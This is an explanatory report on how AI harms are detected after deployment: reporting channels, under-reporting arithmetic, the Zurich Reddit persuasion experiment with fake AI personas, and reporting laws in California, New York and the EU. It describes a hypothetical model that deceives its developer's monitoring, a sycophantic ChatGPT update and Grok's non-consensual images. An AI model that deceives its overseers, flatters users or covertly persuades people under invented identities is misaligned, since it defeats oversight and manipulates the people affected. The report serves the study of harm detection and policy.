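# Detecting emerging harms from AI systems through public reports, user feedback and outside monitoring

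## How a harm becomes a report, and which harms never do

Outside detection of AI harm means learning how AI systems harm people from sources other than the companies that build them, such as complaints, user feedback, public posts, news stories, and tests that outsiders run on systems already in use. Developers test their products before release, but those tests cover only the failures someone thought to look for. When millions of people use a system, some will make requests or use it in situations that no tester tried, and some of the resulting harm is discovered only because the people harmed report it.

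Someone who loses money to a chatbot's bad advice can complain, but people who don't notice that a chatbot has steered them towards an opinion won't know they have anything to report. The hardest question in the field is how far outsiders can detect harms that the victims don't notice. Much of the answer depends on where information gets lost between the harm and the report.

### Terms and channels

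A channel is any route by which people outside an AI developer's staff can make a harm known, including routes not built for that purpose, such as social media threads. A report is one person's or organisation's account of one experience with an AI system. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and several reports may describe the same incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse catches the mistake. A felt harm is one that the affected person notices, while a hidden harm is a harm, or a harmful tendency of a system, that the affected person cannot notice from their own experience.

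Other bodies draw these lines differently, which changes what they count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, and the European Union's AI Act mostly does the same in its definition of a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit, also includes alleged harms and near harms. It remains unsettled whether a thousand repetitions of one failure count as one incident or a thousand.

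Counting database entries can badly misstate the number of cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two cases, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of them bundled many cases together. One of these relied on a statement by OpenAI about its own users.

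Five kinds of channel matter most. Complaint portals let the public write to an official body, which investigates the complaint or passes it on. Feedback buttons inside a product, such as a thumbs-down, send the user's rating to the developer. Incident databases collect accounts of harm involving many systems, mostly from the news. In flaw disclosure, someone who finds a defect, often a security researcher, tells the developer directly, sometimes for a reward. In outside monitoring, researchers, journalists and regulators search for evidence of harm instead of waiting for it.

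Few of these do everything a warning system needs to do. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe a fuller arrangement where people affected by a specific system report their experiences, somebody analyses the reports together over time, and the result triggers action. They knew of no such arrangement in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases cover all systems and collect mainly news events, while flaw disclosure usually resolves one defect at a time.

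### How medicine and aviation came to rely on reports

Reporting systems in other fields grew out of disasters. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the American history. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962 the Kefauver-Harris Amendments added a duty to report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Reports after sale can catch rare dangers that the earlier evidence misses, since these may show up only once very large numbers of people take the drug. Today manufacturers must report to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

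The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator, collects reports of near misses and other hazards. The crew are often the only witnesses to a near miss, and they will keep quiet if they fear losing their licences. The system therefore protects people who report from certain penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise explains that aviation grants limited immunity to encourage people to report safety problems without fear of punishment. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

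Similar arrangements followed for cars and computers. In 1974 Congress required car makers to report safety defects, and in 2000 it ordered an early-warning programme for such defects. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the American defence research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate responses to security flaws.

These precedents are good evidence that reports can reveal dangers that testing missed, but they don't carry over fully to AI. A patient generally knows which pill they took, and a pilot knows that another aircraft came too close, but someone whose job application was rejected by an algorithm may not know that one was used. Drug regulators can also estimate roughly how many people took a medicine, whereas Mengesha and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI harm, the equivalent usage figures either do not exist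 or are not public.

### The chain from harm to report

People can learn from a harm only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system, and reports it, and someone reads the report. If any of these steps fails, an observer who relies on reports cannot tell whether the system is safe or its harms are being missed.

Readers often fail to notice when AI has altered a text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers judged whether LinkedIn posts were human-written or altered by AI. They identified 67.3% of the human posts correctly but only 43.0% of the altered ones, which they labelled human almost as often as AI (275 times against 276). These readers knew they were looking for AI, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. Where a harm depends on people not realising that a machine wrote something, 43% therefore probably overstates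 their chance of noticing. Even readers who recognise AI text may not notice that it has done any damage.

Gradual harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot or damage to a child's emotional balance, rarely produce a single event that someone could notice and record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that its method favours acute and legally visible events.

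Tracing a harm to a particular AI system requires finding out that AI played a part and which system it was. A clinic's chatbot may run on one company's model, through another's cloud service, inside a third company's app, and Sidhu and colleagues note that no single actor sees all the signs of trouble. Sometimes even complete information would not settle whether an AI system caused the harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) assessed ten incidents against a set of criteria for deciding which ones deserve an international response. They found that for psychological harm from chatbots, nobody could tell from any single interaction whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

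A person who has noticed the harm and identified the system still has to tell someone. Under-reporting is the gap between the harms that occur and the harms that people report. Its causes include embarrassment, lack of time, and not knowing where to write. Some people, such as children, hardly report at all. None of the 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a child's own account; each was recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

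People who design reporting systems tend to forget that someone has to read the material. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study based on the AI Incident Database, warns that incident data typically reflects reporting behaviour more than the harms themselves. It gives the example of a contributor who submitted many of the articles attached to incidents, and who described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. Complaint systems can also miss patterns if each complaint is only answered individually. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, sends each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academic researchers have since found troubling trends by analysing those complaints together.

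Human reports are still necessary. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though these services have many automated monitors. They argue that when a harm is spread thinly across many people, reports from those affected may be the only way to detect it.

### The arithmetic of silence

The chain up to the moment a report arrives fits into one line:

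expected reports = people exposed × harm rate × chance of noticing × chance of attribution × chance of reporting

Exposure is the number of people who used a system or were subject to it. Multiplying exposure by the harm rate gives the number of people harmed. The remaining three factors determine how much of that harm is reported, and each applies only to people who passed the previous step. For example, the chance of attribution is the chance that someone who has noticed a harm connects it with the AI system. The formula assumes at most one report per harmed person and leaves out mistaken or malicious reports.

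Two cases show what the factors do. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Easily recognised harm | Rarely noticed harm |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance of attribution | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of reporting | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected reports | 36 | 0.5 |

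The two systems harm equally many people, and victims who understand what happened are equally willing to report, yet one system produces 72 times as many reports as the other. When the expected number of reports is only 0.5, the operator of the channel will probably receive none. If reports arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of receiving none is *e* raised to the power of minus the expected number, which here is *e*^−0.5, or about 61%. For the easily recognised harm, the chance of receiving no reports is effectively zero.

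Real reports do not arrive independently, because one widely shared post prompts others. For the same average number of reports, this clustering makes it more likely that no reports arrive at all, so 61% is somewhat low.

If the operator ran a publicity campaign that doubled the chance of reporting, reports of the easily recognised harm would rise from 36 to 72. The expected number of reports of the rarely noticed harm would rise from 0.5 to 1, leaving a 37% chance of receiving no reports of it. Better forms and buttons also act on the last factor, the chance of reporting, but most of the losses in the right-hand column come from the two factors before it.

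The same calculations show that receiving no reports is weak evidence that few people were harmed. When the expected number of reports is three, the probability of receiving none is about 5%. With the left-hand chances, three reports are expected when about 83 people are harmed, so an operator who receives none has good reason to think the true number is lower. With the right-hand chances, the operator has good reason to think only that the number is below 6,000.

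A large number of reports is also hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues stress that any raw count mixes together the tendency to report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per use. If a product's user base doubles, reports double even if the product is no more dangerous. If a newspaper teaches readers to connect a familiar problem with a chatbot, more of them identify the cause and the count rises again. The rise from two database entries to twelve on chatbots and self-harm could reflect changes in all three quantities. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) defines the missing quantity, the report-to-incidence ratio, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. When there are no false reports, it equals the product of the last three factors, 0.036 in the left-hand column and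 0.0005 in the right. Hardly anybody knows this ratio for an AI system.

### Four classes of harm

Harms differ in which factor brings the count down, and it is useful to sort them that way.

Reporting channels work best for harms that people feel and trace to AI. Even informal channels can work for these. In April 2025, complaints on social media were enough to make OpenAI withdraw a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. But harms that people recognise can still be handled badly. Gomez and colleagues discuss the sexualised fake images that the chatbot Grok produced without the subjects' consent, at a peak of roughly 6,700 an hour. A reviewer who scores each image separately may rate every one as moderately serious and miss the scale of the problem.

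People feel other harms but blame them on something other than AI. Gailmard and colleagues mention lawsuits alleging that AI systems wrongly denied insurance claims for critical care and helped landlords fix rents. A tenant notices the rent but blames the landlord or the housing market, and a patient blames the insurer. They may well complain, but a housing office or an insurance ombudsman will file the complaint under a heading unrelated to AI. An investigator who suspects a particular system can, in principle, still find the harm by searching those files.

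Other harms become visible only when someone compares many cases. A well-qualified applicant who is refused a loan cannot tell from the bank's letter whether the refusal is part of a pattern of discrimination. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that people may not know their experience was inherently problematic until they can compare it with other people's. Reports can make that comparison possible if enough people send them, much as vaccine reports helped to show that a heart inflammation affected mainly younger men. But applicants who see nothing odd in their refusal will not report it, so the comparison has to come from another source, such as matched test applications that differ in one detail.

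Slow harms across a whole population also belong in this group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-level harms with no clear beginning and no single event to report. The way incident databases are designed makes these harms hard to record. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which drew its cases from two such databases, observes that both define an incident as a single event, and one specifies that it must be "sudden". The best figures on standing conditions come from companies that hold transcripts of users' conversations with AI systems. Gomez and colleagues cite two that outsiders could hardly have produced from complaints. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around half a million people, show signs of serious mental-health risk. Anthropic, another AI developer, analysed 1.5 million conversations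 with its model Claude and found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000, with the share rising between late 2024 and late 2025.

The last category is latent behaviours, tendencies of a system that leave outsiders little or no trace. Suppose a model has learned to deceive its developer's monitoring in rare circumstances. If this has not yet harmed anyone, the harm rate in the formula is zero, so the expected number of reports is also zero, however good the channel. If it does cause harm, the developer may see the behaviour in its logs without learning what happened afterwards, while the person harmed sees the consequence but not its cause.

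The law has barely begun to deal with this. California's SB 53, a 2025 law covering the most advanced models, requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues, whose comparison also covered the EU's AI Act, found that this clause was the only working trigger that did not require confirmed harm. However, the developer must first detect the deception itself.

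A harm can change class. Once people learn to associate a problem with AI, they may report to an AI channel what they used to report to their landlord. Latent behaviour changes class less easily, because public awareness doesn't help people describe something they have no means of seeing.

### The Reddit persuasion experiment

An experiment on Reddit is an unusually well-documented case of people being exposed to AI-written comments without noticing. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public tally of changed minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran accounts there that posted comments written by large language models, without telling the members or the moderators.

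The researchers described their method in a draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, generic treatment, the models were given only the post. In the second, personalised treatment, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software generated 16 candidates, a model picked the best through a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers say one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content. The profiling model's instructions, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers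 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The comments changed minds more often than human commenters did, by the forum's own measure. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those in the community's style 9%, against 3% for human commenters. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because the team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, having dropped those that later disappeared. A delta also shows what someone conceded in a thread, which may not be what they believed a month later. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which means people publicly recorded the effect on their opinions 137 times without knowing the cause.

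Many of the comments used invented identities. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the supposed author claimed a personal or professional identity. The figure rises to 67.2% if it includes comments that singled out the identity of the reader or of another group.

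The study came to light because the researchers disclosed it, not because a member complained. They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, as set out in their approved plan. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university, waited for its answer, and told the community on 26 April, five months after some members had argued with the accounts in November.

The researchers report in their draft that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. This is the episode's most striking evidence about how likely people are to notice, but it comes from the people who ran the deception. The forum's rules may also have hidden some suspicion. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing these fake accounts, which suggests that a member who suspected a bot in an ordinary thread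 had reason not to say so there. The silence in the comments therefore shows that nobody publicly accused the accounts, but it is weaker evidence that nobody suspected them.

By the time the researchers came forward, Reddit's administrators had already removed some of the accounts for violating the site's terms. The moderators listed 13 accounts as still active. Jaidka and Ahmed report that 34 took part, so Reddit may have removed about 20. Yet Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said that the company did not know about the experiment until it was over. Staff had caught individual accounts breaking rules but failed to connect them to a single operation, even though the company had far more data than any member.

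People disagree about whether the experiment harmed anyone. The university's ethics commission told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks were minimal, though it also issued the principal investigator a formal warning. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, as saying that the reaction on the forum was itself evidence of harm. It is also unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish. The number of people exposed is uncertain too, because it includes everyone who read the threads as well as those who received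 replies.

Jaidka and Ahmed found a pattern in the AI comments that no single reader could have seen. Compared with human counter-arguments from the same forum, the archived AI comments appealed more to authority, were more adversarial, and relied more heavily on outside sources than on experience. Harms like this show up only when someone compares many cases, although these analysts already knew which accounts to examine. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had since refined its automated tools to detect similar activity. An operator that had not planned to disclose its activity would not have sent the message that moderators received in March.

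## Choosing who runs the channel and who may use it

The moderators of r/ChangeMyView complained about the secret experiment to the University of Zurich. The university could investigate the study and warn the researcher, but it was also judging a project linked to its own people. Anyone who sets up a channel for reporting AI harm faces the same problem, because the organisation that knows a system best and can change it fastest usually has something to lose if a report is true.

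### Developers, organisations that use AI, and outside bodies

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a chatbot built on another company's model. The model's developer can retrain the model, block certain kinds of answers or restore an earlier version. If it keeps transcripts, it can also search millions of other conversations for a reported fault, but it rarely learns what happened to the patient. Fixes cost money, and a complaint it has acknowledged in writing may turn up later in a lawsuit, so its staff have reasons to treat a safety report as an ordinary customer-service ticket. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries where accidents can kill, then asked what AI could borrow. They note that some model developers have no channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms don't always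 capture what the harm was.

The hospital knows much more about the consequences. Its doctors can read the patient's file, and its managers can switch the chatbot off the same day. But the hospital can't repair the model, and it sees only its own patients, so a fault that appears once in each of fifty hospitals looks like a one-off to each. The hospital also chose the product and may be liable for the result, which gives it a motive to blame the patient for misreading the answer.

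People mostly complain to the business they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had trouble with a product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time, and a government agency only 10% of the time. With AI, users deal directly with the company that runs the app. A public body that waits for users to write to it will therefore miss most of what they are willing to report, unless companies pass complaints on.

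An outside body has no product to protect and can compare rival systems, but it usually starts without transcripts or usage figures, and its legal powers limit what it can change. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, and Wei and Heim point to evidence that public reports to regulators improve product safety. But an agency that expects reports to reflect badly on its own record has a reason not to ask for them.

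When a public agency has no regulatory powers, reports pose less risk to both the agency and the people who send them. That is why the American aviation regulator handed its near-miss reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied the arrangement, also using NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener, because the developers compete hard and already resist sharing details of their models. Their workers also have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

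### Seven design choices

The choice of administrator is part of one of seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm |
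| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (the operator knows who reported) or anonymous (nobody does) |
| What happens after a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The policy goal constrains most of the other design choices. A company engineer will describe a mistake candidly to an agency that only wants to learn from it, but will call a lawyer first if the agency can also issue fines. Few systems in the nine industries achieve both learning and enforcement, and Wei and Heim suggest building separate ones, such as a protected channel for industry to share lessons and a channel for citizens whose reports can trigger an audit.

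Opening a channel to more kinds of people usually brings in more information, since each group sees different things. The aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. The US Coast Guard instead runs a single contact point, the National Response Center, and forwards reports to the right agency. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the regulator. Air-traffic staff supplied only 7% of the reports, but they added details to another 7% that someone else had already submitted. The share of incidents reported to AI channels is likely to be far lower, because a misleading answer leaves no physical trace like the mark a bird strike tends to leave on an aircraft.

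Allowing anonymous reports can help employees who fear reprisal, although fear sometimes keeps them quiet even then. It also makes it harder for an investigator to ask the reporter for the transcript. A member of the public complaining about a chatbot usually has less to fear than an engineer at the company that made it, so it makes sense to set different anonymity rules for the two groups.

How early a risk can be reported also matters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A channel that accepts only reports of serious harm would lose nearly all of that evidence.

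### Severe events by law, the rest by choice

Gailmard and colleagues propose that the law require the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges from a model, and security breaches. Everyone else, including users and companies that build on the models, could report lesser harms voluntarily. The FDA already divides reporting roughly this way.

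Legal requirements produce reports that companies would not file voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, which are legally required to report, supply 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's reporting system. They also cite research on American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under these laws, possibly because companies became more careful.

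Gailmard and colleagues argue that broad mandatory reporting criteria bury the agency in inconsistent, low-priority reports. In a hypothetical example, an office can examine 1,000 reports a year. A narrow rule brings in 400 reports, of which 100 are serious, and the office examines them all. A broad rule brings in 40,000, of which 300 are serious. If the staff examine 1,000 of those at random, they will find seven or eight serious cases on average. To find 100, they would need a sorting method that made the share of serious cases among the reports they examine about 13 times higher than among all the reports received.

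With the same numbers, 200 serious cases never reach the office under the narrow rule. These are likely to include the ones nobody foresaw when writing the list, which is a problem for a scheme meant to discover unknown risks. Narrow rules also let companies stay silent about serious cases that fall just outside them. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet about breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this gap, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague rules are no better, because companies can interpret them in their own favor. When American car makers' duties to hand over documents about defects were unclear, some denied that a problem was a defect, or that it concerned safety.

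Industry has its own reasons for preferring precision. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, would be filing the reports. In slides for a government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum urged exact definitions and warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis.

Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow list of events that must be reported and widen it through regular reviews. California did this with its data-breach law, which legislators amended to cover new kinds of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. But reviewers need evidence of what the list misses, and most of it has to come from voluntary reports, where under-reporting is worst. Defining the mandatory events by their outcome would help. A rule that covers any death or hospital admission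 linked to an AI system is narrow enough to limit the number of reports, but it also covers harms with causes that nobody predicted. It still depends on someone linking the harm to the AI system, so it would do little to reveal hidden harms.

### California and New York

When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California followed that September with SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) now runs a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident", according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

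That term covers much less than it seems to. According to the statute, which an archive of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an incident must involve a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and must be one of these:

- unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
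- loss of control of the model, causing death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- deception of the developer by the model, under the clause already described, which requires no actual harm

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

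Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, although officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

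The office must publish yearly summaries, the first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The summaries will contain anonymised totals, and CalMatters, a Californian news site, points out that readers won't learn which models were involved. They will also cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so a low total could mean that there were few incidents or that staff left many of the public's reports unread.

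Like the design Gailmard and colleagues proposed, SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and lets everyone else report voluntarily. But they wanted the voluntary route to collect lesser harms, whereas California applies the same catastrophic definition of "critical safety incident" to reports from the public and from companies. The law requires the Department of Technology to reconsider each year what counts as a frontier model or a frontier developer, but not what counts as a critical safety incident.

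New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California's law does. Like that law, it lets the public submit reports, makes review of those reports optional and exempts reports from records requests. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay its costs. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, so New York will have a regular opportunity to widen the definition.

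### Three doors in Brussels

The European Union's AI Act has a wider scope, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most widely used AI, offers three reporting routes, each for a different group of people.

Anyone can use the complaints tool, but the office accepts complaints only about systems that it alone supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists these as systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page adds that complainants must give their names and describe an alleged infringement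 of the AI Act. The office handles complaints confidentially and may refer them to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

The whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports, and the office can still ask the sender follow-up questions. Only people with a professional connection to a provider may use it, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The last route is for "downstream" companies, which build their own products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page invites them to email a signed and reasoned complaint if they think the model's maker has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the Act.

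Those three articles set out the duties of model makers, including the duty of those with the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the public complaints tool does not cover them. A user who believes that a developer has failed to look for dangerous behaviour in its model therefore cannot complain to the AI Office, while an employee or a business customer can. This is partly reasonable, because insiders and companies that test a model heavily are more likely to have evidence of a hidden harm. But it also excludes academics and campaigners who test models without building products on them.

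It is unclear when the Act's best-known reporting duty takes effect. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and in 2025 the European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, then delayed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. But the delay may not apply to Article 73, which is in Chapter IX of the Act, because the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes it as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

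Read literally, then, Article 73 may have taken effect on time. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the provisions defining the framework for those systems are among the ones postponed. The duty is therefore probably in force but will apply to almost no systems before December 2027.

A separate duty, already in force under Article 55, requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has published a template for these reports.

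### American complaint lines and the proposed AI hotline

Most American complaints about AI will fall far below California's threshold, so they have to go to agencies with older and broader responsibilities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes complaints about financial products. MedWatch accepts voluntary reports from patients about medicines and medical devices. State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, which applies when a company lies about what its chatbot can do.

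In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that existing complaint channels are too scattered and proposes a single online portal for AI complaints, ideally shared by all 50 states and perhaps hosted by the National Association of Attorneys General. The portal would ask for good and neutral experiences as well as bad ones, because angry people are the most likely to write in. Staff would screen out fake reports and keep personal details out of anything published. Frazier argues that a dedicated portal would get information to the right officials sooner and that people would be more likely to find it than an AI category on another agency's form.

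Gailmard and colleagues oppose separate channels for AI incidents, which they say duplicate work and split the evidence. They would send AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and AI incidents in aviation to the aviation reporting system, with cross-references between agencies.

Gailmard and colleagues make the better case for harms that people blame on something else. A tenant who blames the landlord for a rent set by an algorithm won't call an AI hotline, but an AI label on the housing office's file would help. Frazier's portal suits people who know that AI was involved but don't know which agency covers it. Frazier also writes that consumers will always be the first to experience AI going wrong. Often they will, but someone can experience a failure without recognising it. Asking for positive feedback could then make matters worse, because a user whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad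 decision might send in a glowing review.

### How incident databases get their entries

Independent databases accept reports that official channels turn away. According to Wei and Heim, the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (a British-founded collection of AI controversies) and the AI Vulnerability Database invite submissions from anyone, filter them and publish the result. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, instead uses software to crawl the web for news reports of AI incidents and classify them.

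One relies on volunteers and the other on software, but both depend heavily on journalists, whose coverage is a poor sample of harm. A story usually needs something new, a victim willing to talk or a document as proof. News outlets will report the first chatbot to recommend a poisonous recipe but not the five-hundredth, so entries can dwindle while the harm continues. Famous products attract more coverage than obscure ones with the same fault, and places with few technology reporters will look safer than they are. Automation makes the monitor faster and more consistent than volunteers, but it doesn't help find harms that nobody has written about.

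News has one advantage over complaints because reporters sometimes expose harms that the victims had not noticed, by obtaining leaked documents, reading court files or running their own tests. The Reddit experiment became widely known through press coverage, though hardly any of the people who argued with the accounts could have reported it. A database built from news will therefore contain a few hidden harms, but only those that journalists happened to investigate.

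Wei and Heim describe an American database of dam incidents that draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. AI incident databases get far less cooperation from companies and governments, and often lack the technical detail needed to learn why something failed.

### One dangerous answer, two users

Suppose two people who don't work in AI, one in Germany and one in California, each ask a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. Each is told a dose that looks dangerously high, checks it with a pharmacist and decides to report it. Where they can report it depends partly on who made the chatbot.

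| Route | User | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own feedback or contact form | Both | Open |
| AI Incident Database | Both | Open, but editors decide what to publish |
| EU complaints tool, chatbot by the model's own developer | Germany | Within the AI Office's remit, if the user can allege a breach of the AI Act |
| EU complaints tool, another company's app | Germany | Normally outside the remit; possible referral to a German authority |
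| German market surveillance authority | Germany | Open for another company's app, with the same need to allege a breach |
| EU whistleblower tool | Germany | Rejected: no professional connection |
| EU downstream channel | Germany | Rejected: the user has not built a product on the model |
| California's SB 53 portal | California | Form available, but the event does not qualify |
| State attorney general | California | Possible, especially if the company made false claims |
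| MedWatch | California | Suitable if the product is a medical device |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | California | Rejected: not a financial product |

The German user seems better placed, since Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that affected individuals may use the complaints tool. But it is hard to find a rule that the chatbot has broken, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet and the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55. A chatbot that passed itself off as a human doctor might breach the Act's transparency rules, but getting a dose wrong probably breaches nothing that this user can complain about. If the app counts as a medical device, it may well break medical-device law, but the AI Office won't take complaints under other EU laws, so the user would have to start again with a different authority.

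California's SB 53 would not cover the wrong medical answer, because nobody was hurt and the only incident the law recognises without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer. Even a death would not be enough, because bad medical advice is not theft of a model's weights or, on any ordinary reading, loss of control. If the same advice killed 60 people, it would pass the casualty threshold but still fall outside the law, because the model had not helped with a weapon, committed a crime unsupervised or escaped anyone's control. The attorney general would be a more promising place to report the answer if the company had advertised its medical advice as reliable.

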